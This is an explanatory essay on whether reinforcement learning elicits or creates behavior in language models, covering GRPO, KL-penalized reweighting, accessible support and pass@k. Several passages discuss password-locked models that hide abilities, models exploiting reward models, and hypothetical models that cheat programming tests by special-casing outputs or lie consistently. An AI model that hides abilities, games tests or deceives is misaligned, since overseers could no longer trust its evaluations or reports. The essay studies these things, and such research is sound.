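# Reinforcement learning as elicitation or creation of behavior in language models

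## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained language model

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the program is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Since 2024, AI developers have applied it heavily to language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, and the models have become much better at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. Researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Some think the model could already produce the solutions and training only makes them more frequent, while others think training adds solutions the model had no practical way of reaching before. The answer depends on what a language model is and what a single step of training does to it.

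### A distribution over text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To get a response, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until an end marker comes up or the response hits a length limit. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

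P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

So a model has a distribution over answers to a question rather than a single answer. If the correct solutions to a problem have a total probability of 2%, about one sample in fifty will be correct.

A setting called temperature controls how closely the program follows the model's probabilities when it draws a token. At temperature 1 the program uses them unchanged. At temperature T it raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the total to 1, so two tokens at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, or 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Temperature can greatly affect a long response, so any claim about what a model does depends partly on how someone sampled from it. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found about 12 occurrences of the word "wait" per thousand tokens in one trained model's mathematics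 solutions at temperature 1, but 76.5 at temperature 0.6.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict text, using a large body of writing and code, and not trained further. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may continue a question without answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics problems and recorded how often each one answered at all. The models from Meta and DeepSeek answered more often when a template, a fixed wrapper of instructions, presented the problem as a conversation with an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, and adding one could sharply lower their scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks on the bare questions and 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used for its own model. Liu and colleagues suspect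 that Alibaba included question-and-answer text in pretraining.

It is hard to measure how much reinforcement learning adds, because the model's score before training depends on the prompt template. In one run that Kou and colleagues evaluated, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but they note that the base model scores low under that run's template. Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

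### Base model and starting model

Few models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Many developers add mid-training, which is further text prediction on selected material such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and still call the result a base model. Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Preference tuning then shifts the model toward the kind of response that people favor in comparisons. In *Tulu 3* (2024), reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes only after these stages.

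*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it first, a procedure now known as zero RL. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the company fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning a second time.

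The starting model is the checkpoint from which a run of reinforcement learning begins. It may be a base model or one that has already gone through any of the stages just described. Papers do not always distinguish these cases clearly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used true base models for mathematics. For programming, it followed the usual practice and compared runs that started from fine-tuned checkpoints, one of which had already been trained on R1's output. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists five "base models", at least three of which are instruction-tuned or distilled. A finding that reinforcement learning added nothing to such a checkpoint would not show whether its abilities came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

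### One round of training

*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training a language model on scores from a program that checks its answers. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences.

R1-Zero's training is a full-scale example of this cycle. At each step, the model produced 16 rollouts (complete sampled responses) for each of 32 questions with known answers. It sampled at temperature 1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, later raised to 65,536. A program then compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against tests. The program also gave some reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Nothing graded the content of the reasoning; DeepSeek avoided neural reward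 models here because it had seen models learn to exploit them. The training algorithm then updated the model's weights. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each response against the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, its advantage is

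Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the group has 8 rollouts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by 7 instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The update nudges the weights to make every token in the two correct responses more probable at its position, and every token in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so a pointless or mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

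GRPO limits the size of the change in two ways. It clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, so moving the ratio beyond a set range in the rewarded direction doesn't improve the training objective further. It also usually penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy. For R1-Zero, this penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the model near the base for long.

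Rare successes are reinforced most strongly. If 1 response in 8 is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Liu and colleagues consider this a flaw because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always passes, and their corrected version drops the division. They also object that the original GRPO formula divides by response length, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Training can then lengthen wrong answers needlessly, and they argue that this may explain some of the growth in response length that people took for deeper thinking.

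If none of the 8 responses is correct, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. As Cai and colleagues spell out, the reward-driven part of the update for that question is then zero. The same happens when all 8 responses are correct, and *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that mix correct and incorrect responses. For a hard question, most groups contain no correct response. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 contains no correct response about 98% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none about 94% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore proposes drawing more samples for hard questions, which helps when the success rate is low but not when it is zero.

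### Learning from its own samples

These methods are on-policy, meaning they learn only from responses that the current version of the model has produced. (The "policy" is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next token.) Liu and colleagues conclude that if a model cannot sample even one correct solution, reinforcement learning cannot improve it.

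Reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce if a model fails at every problem, but a model that fails at one problem can still improve on it by practicing others. All problems share one set of weights, so training on those the model sometimes solves also changes its responses to those it never solves. A problem with no correct responses at step 100 may have some at step 5,000. *DeepSeekMath* provides a little evidence that these changes matter. It compared fine-tuning on correct responses sampled once, from the initial model, with fine-tuning on correct responses sampled afresh as the model changed. The two methods performed about equally early in training, but fresh samples did clearly better later. Much of the debate among researchers is about how far such changes can take a model from where it started.

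Imitation does not have this limit, because it can raise the probability of a solution the model would never have sampled. *DeepSeekMath* presents supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as the same kind of update, in which each token's probability moves according to a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is 1 for every token, so the update makes the supplied solution more likely. When a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models, which changed their habits drastically. Kou and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens to 3.25, while its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 35.8% to 89.5%.

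Yue and colleagues treat distillation and RLVR as fundamentally different because a teacher can teach reasoning patterns that the student lacked. Some methods combine the two. Cai and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, then run GRPO. Gains from such a combination cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

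### Where the dispute came from

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning hidden, so outsiders had little to examine.

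DeepSeek's January 2025 account was far more open and made a bolder claim. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over its steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that a model given only the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies by itself.

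The claim that the model had discovered reflection soon ran into trouble. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the very model from which R1-Zero came, and found it already writing "Aha" and "wait" and going back to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not reliably the more accurate ones. Kou and colleagues later traced the word through the training history of many open models. OLMo-3, whose developers released its checkpoints from every stage, gives the clearest sequence:

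| OLMo-3 7B after | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Final base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word "wait" first appeared after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency. Reinforcement learning almost never introduced the word when the base model lacked it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that started from such base models, with a median accuracy gain of 42.9 points, and "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of them. The exception started from a Qwen3 model whose pretraining may have included reasoning traces. These results cover only one word, in models of up to 32 billion parameters doing mathematics, and a model can check its work without writing "wait". Still, a rising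 count of "wait" is poor evidence that a model discovered a new behavior during reinforcement learning.

A deeper question was whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *DeepSeekMath* reported in February 2024 that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but didn't increase the number of problems for which at least one of several samples was right. Few people paid attention to this result at the time. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues made the argument more general, reporting that base models given enough attempts solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions do. Researchers have debated the issue since.

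Reinforcement learning may add new behavior to a pretrained language model, or it may only change how often existing behavior appears. Which of these is true could affect what a theory of the pretrained model can predict. If all the behavior was there beforehand, a good theory might also predict how the model will tend to act after training, such as whether it will be honest or exploit a faulty test. If training adds behavior, the theory could be correct about the pretrained model and still miss what matters in the trained model.

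## What it means for a behavior to be elicited or created

People who think reinforcement learning only draws out what was "already in the model" can mean at least three things. They can mean that the pretrained model gives the behavior some probability above zero, however small, that someone could get the behavior from the model in a practical number of tries, or that the model has the component skills or internal features from which training could assemble the behavior. A behavior can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting another. For example, a proof that a model would write once in a trillion samples has a probability above zero, but a practical number of tries would almost certainly not produce it.

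### Probability above zero

A model's strict support is the set of all responses to which it gives a probability above zero. For a language model, that is almost every possible text. At each position, the network computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. Whoever runs the model can still exclude texts by changing how tokens are sampled, for example by skipping all but the most likely ones.

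Even a network with random weights passes this test. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and assigns each token about the same probability. It would produce a particular 500-token proof about once in 10²⁵⁰⁰ samples.

### The reweighting formula

Strict support matters to the dispute because of a mathematical result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀ is the starting model and q is the trained one, then

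KL(q‖p₀) = the sum over all responses y of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p₀(y))

For each response, the logarithm measures how many times more probable the trained model makes it, and the sum averages this over the responses the trained model gives. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Training with the penalty tries to maximize

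J(q) = (average of R(y) under q) − β × KL(q‖p₀)

where R(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the price of moving away from p₀. The best possible q is

q\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the p₀ terms cancel and leave

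J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q‖q\*)

The first term is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so J is highest when q = q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. Like any Bayesian update, the formula can't raise a probability of zero, because it multiplies p₀(y) by the exponentiated reward. This is probably the cleanest theoretical argument that reinforcement learning only elicits behavior.

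The formula allows very large improvements, though. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the starting model's success rate. The success rate at the optimum is

p × e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β))

With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is e¹⁰, or about 22,026. This raises a success rate of 0.1% to 22.03 / (0.999 + 22.03), or about 95.7%, without changing the relative probability of any two correct solutions.

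If a model succeeds with probability p before training, a trained model that always succeeds must have a KL divergence of at least −ln p from the original. Removing every wrong response and keeping the correct ones in their old proportions achieves this minimum. Each correct response becomes 1/p times as probable, so the divergence is ln(1/p), which equals −ln p.

| Starting success rate | Success rate at the optimum (β = 0.1) | KL cost of always succeeding |
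| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 2.3 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 20.7 nats |

The penalty for making success certain grows slowly as the initial success rate falls. Starting from one in a billion instead of one in a thousand makes success a million times rarer but only triples the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 from one in a thousand, which is less than the reward of 1, and 2.07 from one in a billion, which is more. The final success rate can also change abruptly with β. A model that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13% at β = 0.2, but halving β makes it succeed most of the time. A sudden jump in a benchmark score is therefore compatible with reweighting alone.

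Real training can change a behavior's probability by less or more than the formula predicts. It can fall short because it reinforces only the responses it samples. If DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's responses on one question with a fixed success rate of one in a billion, the chance of seeing even one success would have been about 0.5%. Training can also go further than the formula predicts, because each time DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference copy, the current model became the new p₀ and the multipliers compounded. Three rounds at β = 0.1 that each reached their optimum would raise a probability of one in a billion to 99.99%. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and nothing in the objective favors staying near the starting model. Dropping the penalty may matter less than this suggests. According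 to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved the same distance.

Wu and colleagues also prove that ideal reweighting with a pass-or-fail reward can never lower a model's chance of solving a problem in k attempts, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor of at least 1. If a trained model can no longer solve problems that its starting model could, as happens in many runs, then training did something other than this reweighting.

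### Why strict support settles nothing

The formula also works in reverse. For any trained model q, the reward R(y) = β ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) makes q the optimum, provided p₀ is above zero everywhere. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning is also a reweighting of the starting model, with the examples in the role of the reward. One could do the same for pretraining. A network with random weights gives some probability to every sentence in the training data, so by the test of strict support, pretraining only elicits English that the network could already produce. Because this test classifies all possible training as elicitation, it can't help decide whether reinforcement learning elicits behavior or creates it.

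AlphaZero is the hard case for anyone who relies on strict support. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's program learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network started with random weights, so it played at random. Before each move, the program ran a tree search that simulated continuations of the game, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search produced better move probabilities than the network had supplied. Training then moved the network's suggestions toward the search's probabilities and its estimates toward the actual result of the game. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it.

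A random player may pick any legal move, so every winning move was possible from the start. If each position offered 30 legal moves, a random player would play a particular winning sequence of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. Under strict support, training elicited superhuman chess from the random weights, a description few people would accept. During training, the program also discovered on its own the twelve openings most common among human players, and nobody would expect to find those openings in the random weights.

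AlphaZero is a counterexample to any general argument that reinforcement learning can only elicit behavior, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates much in practice when it starts from a pretrained model. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its world and 5,000 specialized processors generating games. Because it played against itself, every game that wasn't drawn had a winner, so it could learn from the start even when it played terribly. A language model with random weights would take impractically long to get any reward from a hard mathematics problem.

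### Accessible support

Li and Liu propose a more practical test based on a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and optimization. Training elicits a capability if it makes behavior within the accessible support more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behavior into the accessible support. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic aid and offer no single way to measure it. Wu and colleagues define a measurable version, in which a question is accessible at a threshold ε if the probability that one sampled response answers it correctly is greater than ε.

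Reweighting can then also be creation. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000. Training that raises the model's chance of solving a question from one in a million to 2.2%, as in the table above, only reweights responses the model could in principle have given, but it also makes an inaccessible solution accessible. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that reweighting can expand practical access. Much of the argument over whether reinforcement learning "merely reweights" is therefore misplaced, because a reweighting can be small or extremely large.

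Li and Liu sort post-training into four regimes according to where the target behavior starts out.

| Regime | The behavior before training | What training has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model produces it readily, and examples of it are plentiful | Make it steadier |
| Tail reweighting | It is rare in one attempt but turns up in many | Find the rare successes and make them common |
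| Barrier-crossing discovery | It depends on a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Change how the model arrives at its attempts |
| Unsupported | It never turns up, either in samples or in examples | Bring in new information, since there is nothing to reinforce or imitate |

Following instructions and keeping to a format usually belong in the top row, where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have much the same effect. Tail reweighting is the regime easiest to mistake for creation, because its gains can be so large. Li and Liu's test for it is to draw many more samples from the starting model and see whether the behavior appears. They also warn against comparing reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning in this regime, because reinforcement learning has a checker that picks out rare successes. The fair comparison is fine-tuning on successes picked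 out by the same checker.

A barrier is harder to distinguish from a rare tail. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. A complete solution then appears about once in 10²⁰ samples. If a program can check each step and build on the correct ones, the model needs about 100 tries per step, or about 1,000 in all. In terms of probability alone, this barrier is an extremely rare tail, because a solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. It differs from other rare tails because partial progress can be recognized and saved. Whether a behavior is behind a barrier therefore depends partly on the tools used with the model.

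Li and Liu define the unsupported regime by p₀(y) = 0, where their formula breaks down. But they acknowledge that a softmax gives nonzero probability to so many sequences that strict support is too weak a notion for judging capability. Under the literal definition, the regime is therefore almost empty. It makes more sense as a limiting case, covering behavior too improbable for any feasible amount of sampling or search to find. Li and Liu add that unsupported behavior isn't permanently impossible, since more pretraining, different data or a new architecture could change its status.

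### Creation and the training pipeline

Li and Liu's central claim is that the creation of a capability should be attributed to the whole training pipeline, not to reinforcement learning as such. A reward only ranks candidates that have already been generated. Reinforcement learning elicits behavior when those candidates are ordinary samples from a model that stays close to its starting point. The same reward can help create a capability if search, tools or interaction with an environment supply candidates that ordinary sampling would practically never reach. Fine-tuning can also create a capability when search or a stronger model supplies the examples.

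AlphaZero fits this claim well. The part of its network that proposes moves learned to copy the tree search, using the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning, and never learned directly from wins and losses. The whole system is a triumph of reinforcement learning, but a large part of the improvement at each step came from the search, and it isn't obvious how far the network would have got without it.

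The claim less clearly covers a plain RLVR run, with no search and no tools. If practice on easier problems enabled the model to solve a problem it previously had no practical chance of solving, the accessible support would have grown, which is creation by Li and Liu's definition. Yet none of the mechanisms they say cause creation would have been at work, unless the checker's verdicts on the easier problems count as new information. Li and Liu answer a related worry, that they underestimate the dynamics of optimization, by saying that no optimizer can amplify behavior that is never generated. That is true at any one moment, but the model may start to generate the behavior later in the run.

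It seems better to define elicitation and creation by their outcome and investigate the mechanism separately. Under this definition, training creates a capability whenever it enlarges the accessible support, whether through search, tools, a teacher or the rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Is the line arbitrary?

One objection is that accessible support has no natural boundary. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. Someone who draws 100 samples has about a 1% chance of seeing a solution, while someone who draws 100,000 is almost certain to see one. If training then raises the success rate to 90%, the first person will probably conclude that training created the behavior and the second that training elicited it, even though both compared the same two models.

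*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a budget in its definition of a model's capability boundary, which is the set of problems the model would solve at least once under unlimited resampling. But a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited samples even a terrible model will produce the right answer by luck, and the boundary includes every problem whose answer the model could possibly write. Any actual measurement still requires a budget, and the paper's experiments stop at 64 attempts.

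Zhai and colleagues also count rounds of interaction with the environment as a budget, separate from the number of attempts. For example, a model with a search tool that has to name the nationality of a film's director needs one search to find the director and a second to look that person up. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it guesses correctly. A fuller list of budgets would also include response length, the choice of prompts, and the temperature.

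I think the boundary is useful even though, as the objection says, it moves. The sensible sampling budget depends on what one wants to know. Somebody who asks whether a product will work cares about one attempt, or a few. For the question of what a training run can reinforce, the relevant budget is the number of rollouts the run can generate, and here there is a real threshold. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that the probability a pretrained model puts on good responses determines whether later training can succeed, and also whether picking the best of many samples can. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this experimentally. It trained models to produce a target quotation, with a reward only for success, and used 10,000 samples to estimate how often each model produced it before and after. The starting probability strongly affected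 whether the training worked. Models with no appreciable probability of producing the quotation at the start, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, failed to learn it.

A definition can also use more than one threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two, one below which success is practically impossible and another above which the model solves the task reliably. The tasks in between are the frontier of learning, where an occasional success may be a lucky guess. A run that takes a problem from the impossible region to the reliable one differs greatly from a run that starts at the frontier, and small changes to either threshold don't alter that. One can also skip thresholds and report success rates before and after training. Gains from 10⁻³ to 90% and from 10⁻¹² to 90% look identical on a benchmark, but the relative increase is a billion times larger in the second case.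 However, a probability as low as 10⁻¹² can't be measured by drawing samples.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures how much information fine-tuning takes from the training data and stores in the model's weights, which requires no sampling budget. The measure is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels in order, each using the model as trained up to that point, minus the bits the final model would need for the same labels. This total should be small if the model already had the ability, because a few examples should be enough to elicit it, and larger if training has to teach the ability. For random labels the total is near zero, as it should be, because they contain nothing general to learn. The measure applies to fine-tuning on labeled data, and extending it to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text,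 would take further work.

### Having the parts

A model may fail at a task in any practical number of attempts and still have everything the task requires. It may be able to do each step of a calculation but never string the steps together, or its internal activations may represent the right answer even though its output doesn't reflect it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classes a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model would have to acquire it through training.

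There is some evidence that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" over them. An ability that seemed lost came back after a few steps of further training on a related task.

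But having the parts is a very weak standard if any amount of assembly is allowed. Anyone who has learned how the pieces move has all the parts of grandmaster chess, yet most of us would still say that the grandmaster can do something the beginner can't, and that years of practice created the difference. So this meaning of "already in the model" also needs a limit, this time on how many examples or training steps it takes for the behavior to appear. It is hard to believe that a single example taught the skill, but the claim that the skill was there all along means little if the behavior took a million examples to appear. The interpretation of later experiments on combining skills depends on this limit.

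### Hidden abilities that are known to be there

Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model had an ability before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities that a model already had. They fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a strong model when the prompt included a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and used Pythia-1B, a far smaller model, as the source of the weak answers. The locked model programs well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

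On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one area also recovered performance in others, in some cases even areas that had a different password. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so recovery this fast is good evidence that the model already had the ability, and in these experiments we know that it did.

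Reinforcement learning was less dependable. Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded the locked model for correct answers without giving it demonstrations. This recovered most of the lost performance in programming and in criticizing code. It did worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B's answers are so poor that a model imitating them almost never produces a correct one. When they locked a model to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The model had the ability in every case, but whether training recovered it depended on how often the locked behavior succeeded. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and so is a long series of failed samples.

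The experiment also shows that accessible support depends on the prompt. To someone with the password, the locked model's programming skill is accessible, and training it to program without the password is elicitation. Someone without the password may sample thousands of times and conclude that training created the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical inputs, and possesses it if it would perform well on some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. They concede that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability, since a better prompt may always exist.

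These locks may not resemble anything in ordinary models, because fine-tuning may make only a shallow change that more fine-tuning easily reverses. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place from the beginning, on a toy task of applying chains of simple functions to four numbers. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, though still not much. They also note that they had trained the strong behavior specifically for each task, which may have made it easier to bring back than a naturally hidden ability. Another difference they mention is that the weak behavior was an attempt at the right kind of answer, which gave reinforcement learning something to start from. A real model might never try anything close. If so, the experiments make elicitation look easier than it usually is.

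### Ability and propensity

Ability is what a model can do under favorable conditions, and propensity is how often it does something under ordinary ones. For example, a password-locked model can program well but rarely does so without its password. A disposition is a consistent pattern of propensities across many situations, such as honesty or a habit of exploiting flawed tests.

Success rates mix ability and propensity. If a model's score on single attempts rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems or become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Allowing many attempts makes the score a better measure of ability but discards information about propensity. Suppose two models both know how to cheat on a programming test by special-casing the expected outputs, but one cheats in 1% of attempts and the other in 90%. Over 500 attempts, the first has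 a 99% chance of cheating at least once, so a test of whether each model can cheat will give the same result for both, even though users will find them very different.

Propensities can also change a lot with little KL divergence. By the same arithmetic as before, raising a behavior's frequency from 1% to 100% takes 4.6 nats, less than it takes to make a one-in-a-thousand solution reliable. Eliminating the behavior takes −ln(0.99), or 0.01 nats. Pretraining data includes both honest and dishonest text, and pretrained models can readily produce either, so the individual acts involved in most of the dispositions people worry about are well within the accessible support before reinforcement learning begins.

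A disposition is a pattern across many acts. Suppose a base model lies in one out of ten situations where it could, independently each time. It would lie in all of 20 such situations about once in 10²⁰ tries. Consistent lying is then inaccessible even though each lie is accessible, so whether training has elicited a disposition or created one can depend on whether we look at single responses or at the pattern. But the lies are probably not independent. A base model continuing a story about a con man will lie repeatedly, because the prompt makes all the lies likely together. If such a prompt exists, consistent lying was also accessible before training.

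## How pass@k is computed and what it can show

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before training, researchers let it try many times and check every answer. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem passes the check, averaged over a set of problems. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it measures coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a starting model given 1,000 attempts solves every problem its trained version solves, training probably elicited those solutions. But the result depends on how the checker treats lucky answers, how many samples the researchers draw, and how they draw them.

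### The estimator

The measure comes from code generation, where a computer can test a program by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, and tested it on 164 programming problems called HumanEval. They took pass@k from earlier work but changed how to estimate it. The obvious method is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any passes, which gives noisy results. They instead drew a larger number n, counted the correct samples c, and calculated

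pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 samples from 10, and 56 of them use only the 8 wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

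A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.672 for the same data, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose the model's true success rate is 20%, which makes the true pass@5 0.672. The simpler formula matches that value here because exactly two of the ten samples were correct, but the number of correct samples varies from one set of ten to another. Averaged over many such sets, the simpler formula gives 0.594, while the estimator gives 0.672.

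The estimator is least reliable when k equals n, because each problem then counts as 1 if any sample was correct and as 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, usually between 128 and 1,024. At the end of a curve, a problem the model solved once in 1,024 attempts counts as much as one it solved 1,000 times. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one lucky response can raise the final score by 3.3 percentage points.

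A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which responses are correct. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100 samples. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. RLVR does have a checker, so pass@k is a reasonable guide to what training could find and reinforce.

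### Why the curves cross

Training often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k at large k, a pattern that Yue and colleagues made famous. This can happen with just two problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%, and after training the rates are 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@k at large k falls from nearly 100% to about 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem.

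| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| After training | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly twice as accurate on a single attempt, but the original model overtakes it at four attempts. Almost all of the original's later gains come from the hard problem, which it has about an 87% chance of solving at least once in 100 attempts.

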